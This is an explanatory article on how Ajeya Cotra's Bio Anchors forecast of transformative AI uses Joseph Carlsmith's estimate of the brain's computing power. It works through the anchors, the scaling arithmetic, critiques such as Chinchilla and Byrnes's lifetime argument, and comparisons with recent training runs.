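# How Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report uses estimates of the brain's computing power

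## What was the report forecasting, and where does its brain figure come from?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually shortened to Bio Anchors, is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In it, Cotra forecasts when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method starts from quantities in biology, the most important being an estimate of how much computation would match a human brain. She took this estimate, about 1e15 FLOP/s, from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith.

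A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second. 1e15 means 1 followed by 15 zeros, and 3e14 means 3 followed by 14 zeros. Many of the quantities in the forecast are uncertain by large factors, so Cotra and Carlsmith compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of 1,000. "Brain FLOP/s" means the rate of computation that would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks.

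### When could someone afford to train it?

Transformative AI could take many forms, which makes it hard to forecast directly. Cotra therefore narrowed the question to a transformative model, meaning a single trained model that would have a transformative effect if many copies of it ran at once. She asked in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train one. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she quantified the effect as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

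The date when training a transformative model becomes affordable is only a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra told Filan that it might arrive sooner, for instance if several specialised models together had a transformative effect before any single model could. It might also arrive later, if developers had enough computing power but lacked suitable data or training environments.

Earlier forecasters in this tradition, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, estimated when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra thought their dates were too early, because having such a computer does not provide the program to run on it. In machine learning, developers find the program by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train,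 a billion times as much.

Training compute is the total FLOP developers use to train a model. Inference compute is the computation the trained model uses when it runs, which Cotra measures in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read about three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words.

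Cotra combines two estimates. The first is the 2020 training compute requirement, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she gives a probability distribution over it. The second is a forecast of how much compute a project will be able to afford in each later year, given trends in prices, spending and algorithms. The probability for a given year is the chance that a project can afford the required compute by then.

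For the first half, Cotra used six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology used as starting points for estimating training compute. Three of them differ only in the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time must pass before the model gets one useful piece of feedback on its behaviour. The table lists the anchors from lowest to highest implied training compute, with the probability Cotra gave each.

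| Anchor | Starting point | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A model of roughly brain-like running cost, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The same running cost, but only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
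| Long-horizon neural network | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement larger than the evolution anchor implies | 10% |

Cotra writes that the weights depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person. She told Filan that the mixture's range for the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. For the last row she assumed that no transformative AI would arrive this century, so the forecast cannot exceed 90% by 2100 whatever happens to prices.

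Combining the halves gives a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid a false impression of precision. A visual summary of the draft by the research group Epoch AI lists the probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. It also gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, the reverse of Cotra's own figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022, and concludes that a date around the 2050s is no longer plausible.

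### Carlsmith's estimate of a sufficient rate

Five of the six anchors, which together carry 80% of the weight, start directly from brain FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

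An amount of computing power can be enough to match the brain without being the minimum needed. Carlsmith's shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. Counting its bricks tells you how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith also did not look for a rate of computation that is uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. If the existing bridge were made of steel instead, no single number of bricks would equal it, but you could still ask how many bricks would do the same job.

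Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which consists of modelling the brain's own mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance and counting the operations. The detail that matters, on his account, is signalling between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends, so a model may summarise or omit the rest. Neurons signal with electrical impulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks it most plausible that each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second. The arithmetic is then:

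- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second
- 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike covers simple models of a spike's effect on the next neuron, and the further factor of 100 allows for complications. A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. There are about 1e11 neurons, so 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The top of that range is enough for a fairly detailed model of a cell's electrical behaviour, more detailed than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

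The sum so far leaves out learning and the brain's other ways of signalling. Learning changes synapses and neurons over time, and the computing power it requires is a significant source of uncertainty. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of the processes involved are slow. The other ways of signalling include further chemical signals, cells other than neurons and local electric fields. He says some of these may be important to what the brain does, but doubts they would add much to the total because they tend to be slower, less precise in space, rarer or less clearly relevant to tasks.

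The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, then scales up to the whole brain. Its estimates vary widely. Moravec put the retina at 1e9 calculations per second, assuming it detects edges and motion. The whole brain is 1e3 to 1e6 times larger, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, energy or something else, which gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and recent neural networks that predict its output use roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Scaling those figures up in the same way gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain.

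Carlsmith also looked at the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them would take about 1e10 FLOP/s. The primary visual cortex holds perhaps 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. Scaling by that share alone would give only 3e11 to 3e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but this assumes the region only classifies pictures, when it also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. The networks also make classification errors that people don't. After allowing for these gaps, Carlsmith takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is not much too low.

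Carlsmith uses the limit method to find an upper bound on the brain's computing power. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Dividing the brain's energy budget by that minimum gives the maximum number of bits it can erase per second, and a further assumption about how many erasures a FLOP involves converts this into a maximum number of FLOP/s. He does not consider the argument conclusive, though some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind. The communication method would infer computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly, mostly to prompt further work, and has not vetted the estimates.

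Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is necessary. His median for one specific type of brain model is around 1e15. He has extensive doubts about these estimates, partly because he is a philosopher by training, neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. A detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, which Beniaguev and colleagues published in 2020, could imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, well above his range. Other evidence suggests figures below his range, since neurons are noisy and redundant and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger, but grants that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show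 that no smaller amount would be.

He also assumes that memory and data movement never slow the computer down, though in practice they often do. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s. If the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is right, ten such chips had the raw speed to match the brain, and the hard part was finding the software. Cotra set out to estimate the cost of finding it.

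### From a sufficient rate to a distribution

Even if a given rate is probably enough, a much smaller one might be too. Cotra needed a distribution over a quantity with a more definite meaning, so in Part 1 of the draft she defined one with a thought experiment. She imagined evolution running again, but with every neuron in every animal replaced by N simple arithmetic units, each performing one FLOP per second, and asked how large N would have to be for roughly human-level intelligence to appear over a similar span of time. Natural selection still designs the brains in this scenario, so the answer does not depend on how good human engineers are. Cotra accounts for their skill separately, with a later adjustment from 1e15 to 1e16.

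Drawing heavily on Carlsmith, Cotra estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 1e13 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Her median was 1e15, or 10,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. She also gave some probability to much higher values, in case the brain does far more computation than the synapse count suggests.

Cotra told Filan that the median assumes each synapse performs one to ten FLOP when it fires, and fires about once a second. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that makes 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, with 1e15 in the middle. The estimate also assumes that processing inside a neuron takes no more than about a thousand times as much computation as processing at a synapse. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so within that limit neurons do not dominate the total. Cotra said people usually object that this is too simple for so impressive an organ, and that there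 must be computation hidden somewhere. Carlsmith had examined many of the places it might be and found most of them implausible. Cotra was content to use his conclusions, but expected other people's judgements to vary a great deal.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work borrows Carlsmith's figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his 1e15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same number and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It then adds two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction. The increase allows for machines being less efficient than the brain, much as Cotra's own adjustment does, and doesn't reflect a new finding about the brain.

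Other estimates are higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 1e16 FLOP/s as a unit of reference, since the question has "no canonical answer", and puts the range in the literature at 1e15 to 1e17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s by allowing 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron per step and 1,000 to 2,000 steps per second, the fastest rate at which a neuron could possibly fire. Much of the gap between this estimate and Carlsmith's 1e15 comes from that step rate. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same FLOP per neuron per step would give only about 9e12 to 9e14 FLOP/s. The higher figure is better evidence about the computation needed to update every neuron at top speed than about what the brain's tasks require.

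Researchers still don't know how much detail those tasks do require. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation of a brain would need. The roles of glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and of slow chemical signals, they write, are still poorly understood. They propose to settle the question by experiment in worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, where researchers can collect data on structure and activity from the same animal. For simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, they find that memory and the links between processors are now the main hardware limits, ahead of raw processing power.

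## How does the brain figure set the size and training cost of the model?

Cotra gives 65% of the weight to the three neural network anchors and another 10% to the genome anchor. In all four, she assumes that running a transformative model would take about as much computation as a brain performs, with an allowance for the state of engineering in 2020. She then estimates how much training such a model would need.

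Cotra measures the computation needed to run the model in FLOP per subjective second rather than FLOP/s because a computer can run a model faster than a person thinks. Epoch AI quotes her example of a language model that uses 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. That model does about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

### Why 1e15 becomes 1e16

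Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s would probably be enough with the right software, but software in 2020 may have been much less efficient than the brain. Using 1e15 directly would also ignore 40 years of research on algorithms, because a forecaster in 1980 could have made the same calculation and arrived at the same model size. Cotra therefore asked how human designs compare with natural ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the project, had compared several machines with their biological counterparts and found that the machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance. An artificial heart uses 10 to 100 times as much energy as a real one, and a dialysis machine about 1,000 times as much as a kidney. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than plants do, but take about 10,000 times as long to generate the energy used to make them.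 Christiano also estimated that the brain does 10 to 100 times as much computation per watt as a graphics chip. That estimate assumes the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, so it isn't independent evidence for that figure. Assuming 1e14 instead would make the gap ten times smaller.

Cotra also compared AI models with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 uses somewhat more, and she thought it reasonable to call it more sophisticated than a bee. These comparisons suggest a smaller penalty than Christiano's machines do, though it is unclear what it means for a language model to be more sophisticated than an insect.

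Cotra told Filan in an interview that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, partly because engineers have worked on cameras for about a century, while evolution had billions of years to shape eyes. But a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person and would not need to do everything a brain does, which she thought might save one order of magnitude. She therefore set the median for the model one order of magnitude above the brain figure, at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Because this adjustment was largely intuitive, she also added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation.

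### From running cost to parameters and data

To estimate how much computation training would take, Cotra needed to know how many parameters the model would have, because larger models generally need more data. In a typical neural network, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass, meaning each time the network processes an input. Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second to be enough. For comparison, each synapse in the brain passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, and very fast human reactions take about a tenth of a second.

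Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra leans towards the lower end because models with fewer parameters need less data, which gives researchers a reason to keep the count down. She divides 1e16 by about 30 to get a median of 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

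She then assumes that the number of data points needed is K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants. Results from learning theory suggest that α is 1, which would make data grow in proportion to parameters. Experiments available in 2020 gave values from 0.37 to 1.39, depending on what the researchers measured. Cotra settled on a median of 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. For 3e14 parameters, her median scaling law gives roughly 1e13 data points.

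### How long does each data point take?

A data point can be one second of reading or several years of work, depending on the effective horizon length. Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her main reason for expecting long horizons is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training methods are far less efficient. AlphaStar, for example, played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Evolution selected people for learning well over whole lifetimes, so it might also take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better.

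She also gives several reasons horizons could be shorter. Human overseers can reward a sensible step at once, much as adults praise children for doing homework that benefits them years later. Developers might break long chains of reasoning into short steps and train the model on those. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned to play well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20.

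If a task needs a mixture of horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* makes the untested suggestion of estimating compute separately for each phase of training, because a language model gets feedback on every word while it learns to predict text but arguably has a longer horizon when it later learns from human ratings.

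### The cost of training

The full formula is:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8**

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and K × P^0.8 is the number of data points. If F is 1e16 and there are 1e13 data points, the formula gives 1e29 FLOP for each second of horizon. The table compares the results at each median horizon with the medians in Part 3 of Cotra's draft.

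| Anchor | Median horizon | Product of the medians | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 3e30 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 3e33 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 3e36 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP |

The products are too low by factors of about 3, 10 and 30. Cotra combined whole probability distributions, and when distributions are lopsided, the median of their product generally differs from the product of their medians. This probably explains much of the gap, because her distribution for the brain has a long tail of high values that affects both F and P. Rounding and uncertainty about K also contribute. Getting 1e13 data points from 3e14 parameters requires a K of about 26, but a worked example in Part 3, about learning to play video games, uses 1,700, which would give about 6.5e14 data points for the same number of parameters. The hand calculation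 shows how the method works, but Cotra's own medians are the ones to use.

### Why the brain figure counts twice

A higher brain figure means that each subjective second of training takes more computation. It also makes the model larger, and a larger model needs more data. The amount of data grows in proportion to P^0.8, and since P is F divided by about 30, it also grows in proportion to F^0.8. Total training computation therefore grows in proportion to F × F^0.8, or F^1.8. Raising F tenfold multiplies it by 10^1.8, or about 63, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude.

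The increase from 1e15 to 1e16 thus multiplied the training estimate by about 60. Carlsmith's uncertainty has a larger effect, because his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in training compute. The horizon, which Cotra considers more uncertain, covers nine orders of magnitude across the three anchors, but training compute grows only in direct proportion to it.

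### The genome anchor

The genome anchor also uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, but it does not derive the number of parameters from that figure. Evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than brains and contain instructions for growing them, rather than directly through all possible brains. Cotra therefore sets the number of parameters at 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome, and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years. With a typical horizon of about five years and one data point per parameter, training takes about 1e33 FLOP; her median is 3e33.

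Here a tenfold change in the brain figure changes the training cost only tenfold. The next table starts from Cotra's medians and varies only the brain figure, so her tenfold increase for engineering stays the same.

| Brain FLOP/s | Medium-horizon training cost | Genome-anchor training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 8e30 FLOP | 3e31 FLOP |
| 1e14 | 5e32 FLOP | 3e32 FLOP |
| 1e15 (Cotra's median) | 3e34 FLOP | 3e33 FLOP |
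| 1e16 | 2e36 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| 1e17 | 1e38 FLOP | 3e35 FLOP |

With a brain estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s, a medium-horizon model would take as much compute to train as Cotra expects for a long-horizon one. With an estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s, it would take slightly less than her short-horizon median and less than the genome anchor.

Cotra doubts that researchers could build a genome-like model soon. Each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per pass, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and designing such a model might require understanding how genes shape a brain. Standard training methods might also fail to find good parameter values. She finds another reading more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary network and the size of the genome only limits how much of its training needs long horizons.

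Even on that reading, she thought the anchor implied that researchers should have had results by 2020. She estimated that training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would cost about $200 million with an ordinary network of a suitable size. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and if the model had to learn only that much information over long horizons, training would cost a little over $2 million. Researchers could have afforded that, but no one had produced such a model despite various attempts.

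### Does the model have to be as large as a brain?

For the neural network anchors, the report sets the size of the model first and then estimates how much data it needs. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind cast doubt on this order. They found that developers make the best use of training compute when they increase data in proportion to parameters, with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and took about the same compute to train, but was trained on less than a quarter as much text.

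Within Cotra's method, this raises the compute needed to train a transformative model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 tokens. Even if one data point covers four or five tokens, that is more than 100 times her figure of 1e13 data points. The exponent α rises from 0.8 to 1, so training compute grows as F^2 and the brain figure matters slightly more. Cotra herself said in 2022 that a model of a given size would need more data than she had thought.

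Several readers objected that a discovery of how to train models with less compute should not make the forecast later, because developers could still use the old method. The forecast moves later only if the model must be as large as a brain, and the Chinchilla result gives a reason to doubt that it must be. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster, and both are hard. Evolution may therefore have made up for scarce data with a larger brain. An AI developer with plenty of text doesn't have this limit, and might match the brain with a much smaller model trained on much more data.

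Others replied that the Chinchilla result describes one kind of language model trained on internet text, much of it poor. People do better than language models on many tasks after the equivalent of a few billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the models' training data, so brains may follow a different scaling law. A larger network also tends to learn more from each new example. If intelligence is largely the ability to learn quickly, a small model trained for a long time could match a brain's existing skills and still be worse at learning new ones.

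The two sides also disagreed about what counts as the brain's training data. A child is not a blank slate, and if evolution counts as part of the training, brains have had an enormous amount of data. But the genome can hold less than a billion bytes, while the brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so most of the detail in an adult brain must come from experience. Evolution may still have supplied a very good learning procedure, which takes far less space to store than knowledge does.

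The reply about learning speed is strong if a transformative model has to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, as Cotra assumed in 2020. By 2022 she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to. She thought automating most of the work of AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the development of more capable ones. Automating one field should be easier than automating every field, so she lowered her estimates of model size and horizon length. This weakens the case for a brain-sized model even if brains do learn more from each example.

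### How large are current models?

Leading American developers generally do not publish the sizes of their best models, so any comparison has to rely on models with published sizes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot kept the same sizes for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

At two FLOP per active parameter, Kimi K2 uses about 6e10 FLOP per token. A person reads about five tokens a second, so this is about 3e11 FLOP per subjective second, roughly 1/30,000 of Cotra's 1e16. It is also less than the 1e12 FLOP/s that Cotra estimates for a mouse's brain. The gap in parameters is smaller, about 300 times, because a model that uses only a few of its parameters at a time can have many more of them for the same compute per token. A model of undisclosed size may be considerably larger, but to reach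 1e16 it would need about 1e15 active parameters, 1,000 times Kimi K2's total.

The amount of training data is much closer to Cotra's estimate. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3e12 subjective seconds of reading, which is within a factor of four of the 1e13 data points she expected for a model 300 times as large. Developers have trained smaller models on more data, as the critics of brain-sized models suggested they could.

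Models can also spend more computation on a hard problem by writing out long reasoning before they answer. But even 30,000 tokens of reasoning from a model the size of Kimi K2 take only about 2e15 FLOP, a fifth of what Cotra's median model would use in one subjective second.

Better algorithms explain part of the gap in size, since 1e16 was an estimate for 2020. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra assumed an annual improvement of about 30%. Six years at the threefold rate would cut the compute needed for a given result about 700-fold. If the whole saving went into smaller models and their correspondingly smaller datasets, F^1.8 implies a model about 40 times smaller, running on roughly 3e14 FLOP per subjective second. Kimi K2 is still about 800 times below that. But we can't infer from its size how large a transformative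 model must be, because it has not made the economy grow ten times faster.

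## How does the brain figure enter the lifetime and evolution anchors?

For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra estimates the total computation needed for training from an amount of computation that brains have already done, without first deciding how large the model must be. Her estimate of human brain FLOP/s is a direct factor in the lifetime anchor but hardly affects the evolution anchor.

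### One lifetime of computation

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. The calculation is:

**1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP**

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s would give 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP for the lifetime anchor. This calculation doesn't use a parameter count, so a tenfold change in the brain figure changes the result tenfold, compared with about 63-fold for the neural network anchors.

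Cotra used the 1e24 FLOP figure as a biological starting point for estimating training compute. Even if a lifetime is the right comparison, she expected training a transformative model to take about 1,000 times as much, or 1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's visual summary of her draft leaves out this step and presents 1e27 as the result of plugging in the brain figure.

Cotra's main evidence for the increase was that AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. The Dota 2 program trained on about 200 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar on about 10,000. None of these models was transformative, and she saw no reason to think a transformative one would need much less data.

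She also returned to Christiano's comparison of machines with their natural counterparts. Raising a brain is more like manufacturing a machine than running one, and engineers compare worse with nature at manufacturing. Human products typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as natural ones, but use only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Her tenfold allowance for the size of the model also supported a higher estimate of training compute, since it alone raises that compute about 100-fold.

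Finally, babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language or the way objects move. Researchers might need extra computation to find out how to build the same knowledge into a model, or the model might need extra training to learn it. Cotra called her choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary and put a wide distribution around it, with a long tail of higher values.

### The cut for amounts already affordable

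This distribution still gave substantial probability to amounts of compute that companies could have bought before 2020. AlphaStar's training run used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If the lifetime anchor were right, there was a fair chance that a run of that size would have produced a transformative model, and a large chance that one costing between $30 million and $1 billion would have. Many companies could have paid that much, yet none had trained such a model. Cotra does not believe markets are always efficient, but she would have expected AI to be earning far more money by then if the anchor were right.

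She therefore reduced the low end of the distributions for all six anchors, setting the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero and leaving everything above 1e27 unchanged. Between those points she applied a discount that shrank steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 1e25 kept about half its probability. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of each of the others. The lifetime anchor's median rose to about 1e28 FLOP.

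Cotra also treated the lost probability as a reason to lower the anchor's weight, which she set at 5%. This limits how much earlier a low brain figure can make the forecast. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the median before the cut would be 1e25, in the middle of the discounted range. The cut would then remove much more of the distribution, raise the median of what remained and give a reason to lower the anchor's weight.

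She also doubted the anchor because it fits badly with her estimates for neural networks. By her formula, a model running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would need far more training than the lifetime anchor allows, even with feedback every second. The anchor could still be right if 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per subjective second were enough and the model got feedback every one to ten seconds. But such a model would have to be much more efficient than a brain, which she thought quite unlikely. The anchor could also be right if researchers found a way to train a large model on far less data than existing trends suggest, but she knew of no plausible way to do this quickly.

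### The case for the lifetime comparison

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that growing up is a better analogy for training than evolution is. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), he compares the genome to the code programmers write for a learning system, growing up to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. In this analogy, engineers do the design work that evolution did for brains, so they would not have to repeat evolution's search.

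Byrnes points out that programmers have designed the well-known learning algorithms by hand. An automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for a person to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute, sometimes running for weeks on a supercomputer, but rest on fairly simple principles.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument, without fully believing it, that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks and that researchers will eventually work it out. Under these assumptions, the efficient-markets argument fails, because no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The amount of data that current models need would also be irrelevant, since a brain-like algorithm would presumably learn about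 as efficiently as a brain. Byrnes thinks it plausible (by which he means a probability above 25%) that training would then cost less than $10 million.

Byrnes also argues that Cotra's 1,000-fold increase partly counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations. On Byrnes's figures, a computer performing 1e15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply the computer's consumption by another 1,000 to account for machines being less efficient than nature. He expects a brain-like program to need less computation than Carlsmith's figure, since programmers can replace a circuit with the function it computes. For example, a single line of code for a sine function might replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a repeating wave.

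The double-counting argument is a good reply to the comparison with manufacturing, but it doesn't account for the extra data. Carlsmith's figure estimates the compute needed to run a brain, not the compute needed to learn with a worse algorithm. Cotra was asking how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would need, and those algorithms did use hundreds or thousands of lifetimes of experience. Byrnes was asking about an algorithm that nobody had found. His argument gives a reason to expect a much lower requirement once someone finds it, but the brain figure doesn't help predict when that will happen.

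Even a brain-like algorithm might need more than the lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP if brains get a head start from evolution. Before a baby's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina, and these may serve as practice data for the visual system. Counting from conception would add almost nothing to the total, but it would still leave out any computation evolution used to develop such data.

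### How do actual training runs compare?

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Developers often keep their training compute private, so larger runs may exist. The table compares several training runs with the three lifetime figures.

| Training run or estimate | FLOP | Multiple of 1e24 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 1e23 | 0.1 |
| **One lifetime of brain computation** | **1e24** | **1** |
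| PaLM, a Google language model, 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | More than 1e25 | More than 10 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | More than 1e26 | More than 100 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5e26 | 500 |
| **Lifetime anchor's median before the cut** | **1e27** | **1,000** |
| **Lifetime anchor's median after the cut** | **1e28** | **10,000** |

Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 1e26 FLOP. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, in a question titled *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*.

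Developers passed 1e24 FLOP years ago without producing a transformative model. If Carlsmith's figure is about right, their training methods were less efficient than human learning. This does not refute Cotra's forecast, since her medians for this anchor were 1,000 and 10,000 times higher, and 1e24 FLOP might still be enough for a better algorithm.

A model can also reach the same total very differently from a brain. Kimi K2 trained on about 3,000 lifetimes of reading, but it uses only about 1/3,000 as much computation per subjective second of text as a brain uses per second. Reading all that text once would therefore take about 1e24 FLOP, almost exactly one human lifetime of computation. Learning from text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the full training run took about 3e24 FLOP. The computation Kimi K2 uses per subjective second is within the range of 1e11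 to 1e12 FLOP that Cotra thought would make the lifetime anchor most plausible.

Comparing recent training runs with 1e27 and 1e28 is harder because those medians are based on 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, five years of progress would make Grok 4's training run equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, ten times the lifetime anchor's median after the cut. At the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, the run would be equivalent to about 2e27 FLOP, between the two medians. The faster rate would make the lack of a transformative model much stronger evidence against the anchor.

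An individual model's algorithms may also differ from the industry average. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. If so, adjusting Grok 4's compute for the industry's average progress would overstate its effective compute.

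### Counting the computation in evolution

The evolution anchor replaces one person's childhood with the history of animals that had neurons. Cotra's calculation is:

**1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP**

The first neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 2e16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 1e16. The other two numbers describe nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s, a little over 1 FLOP/s per synapse.

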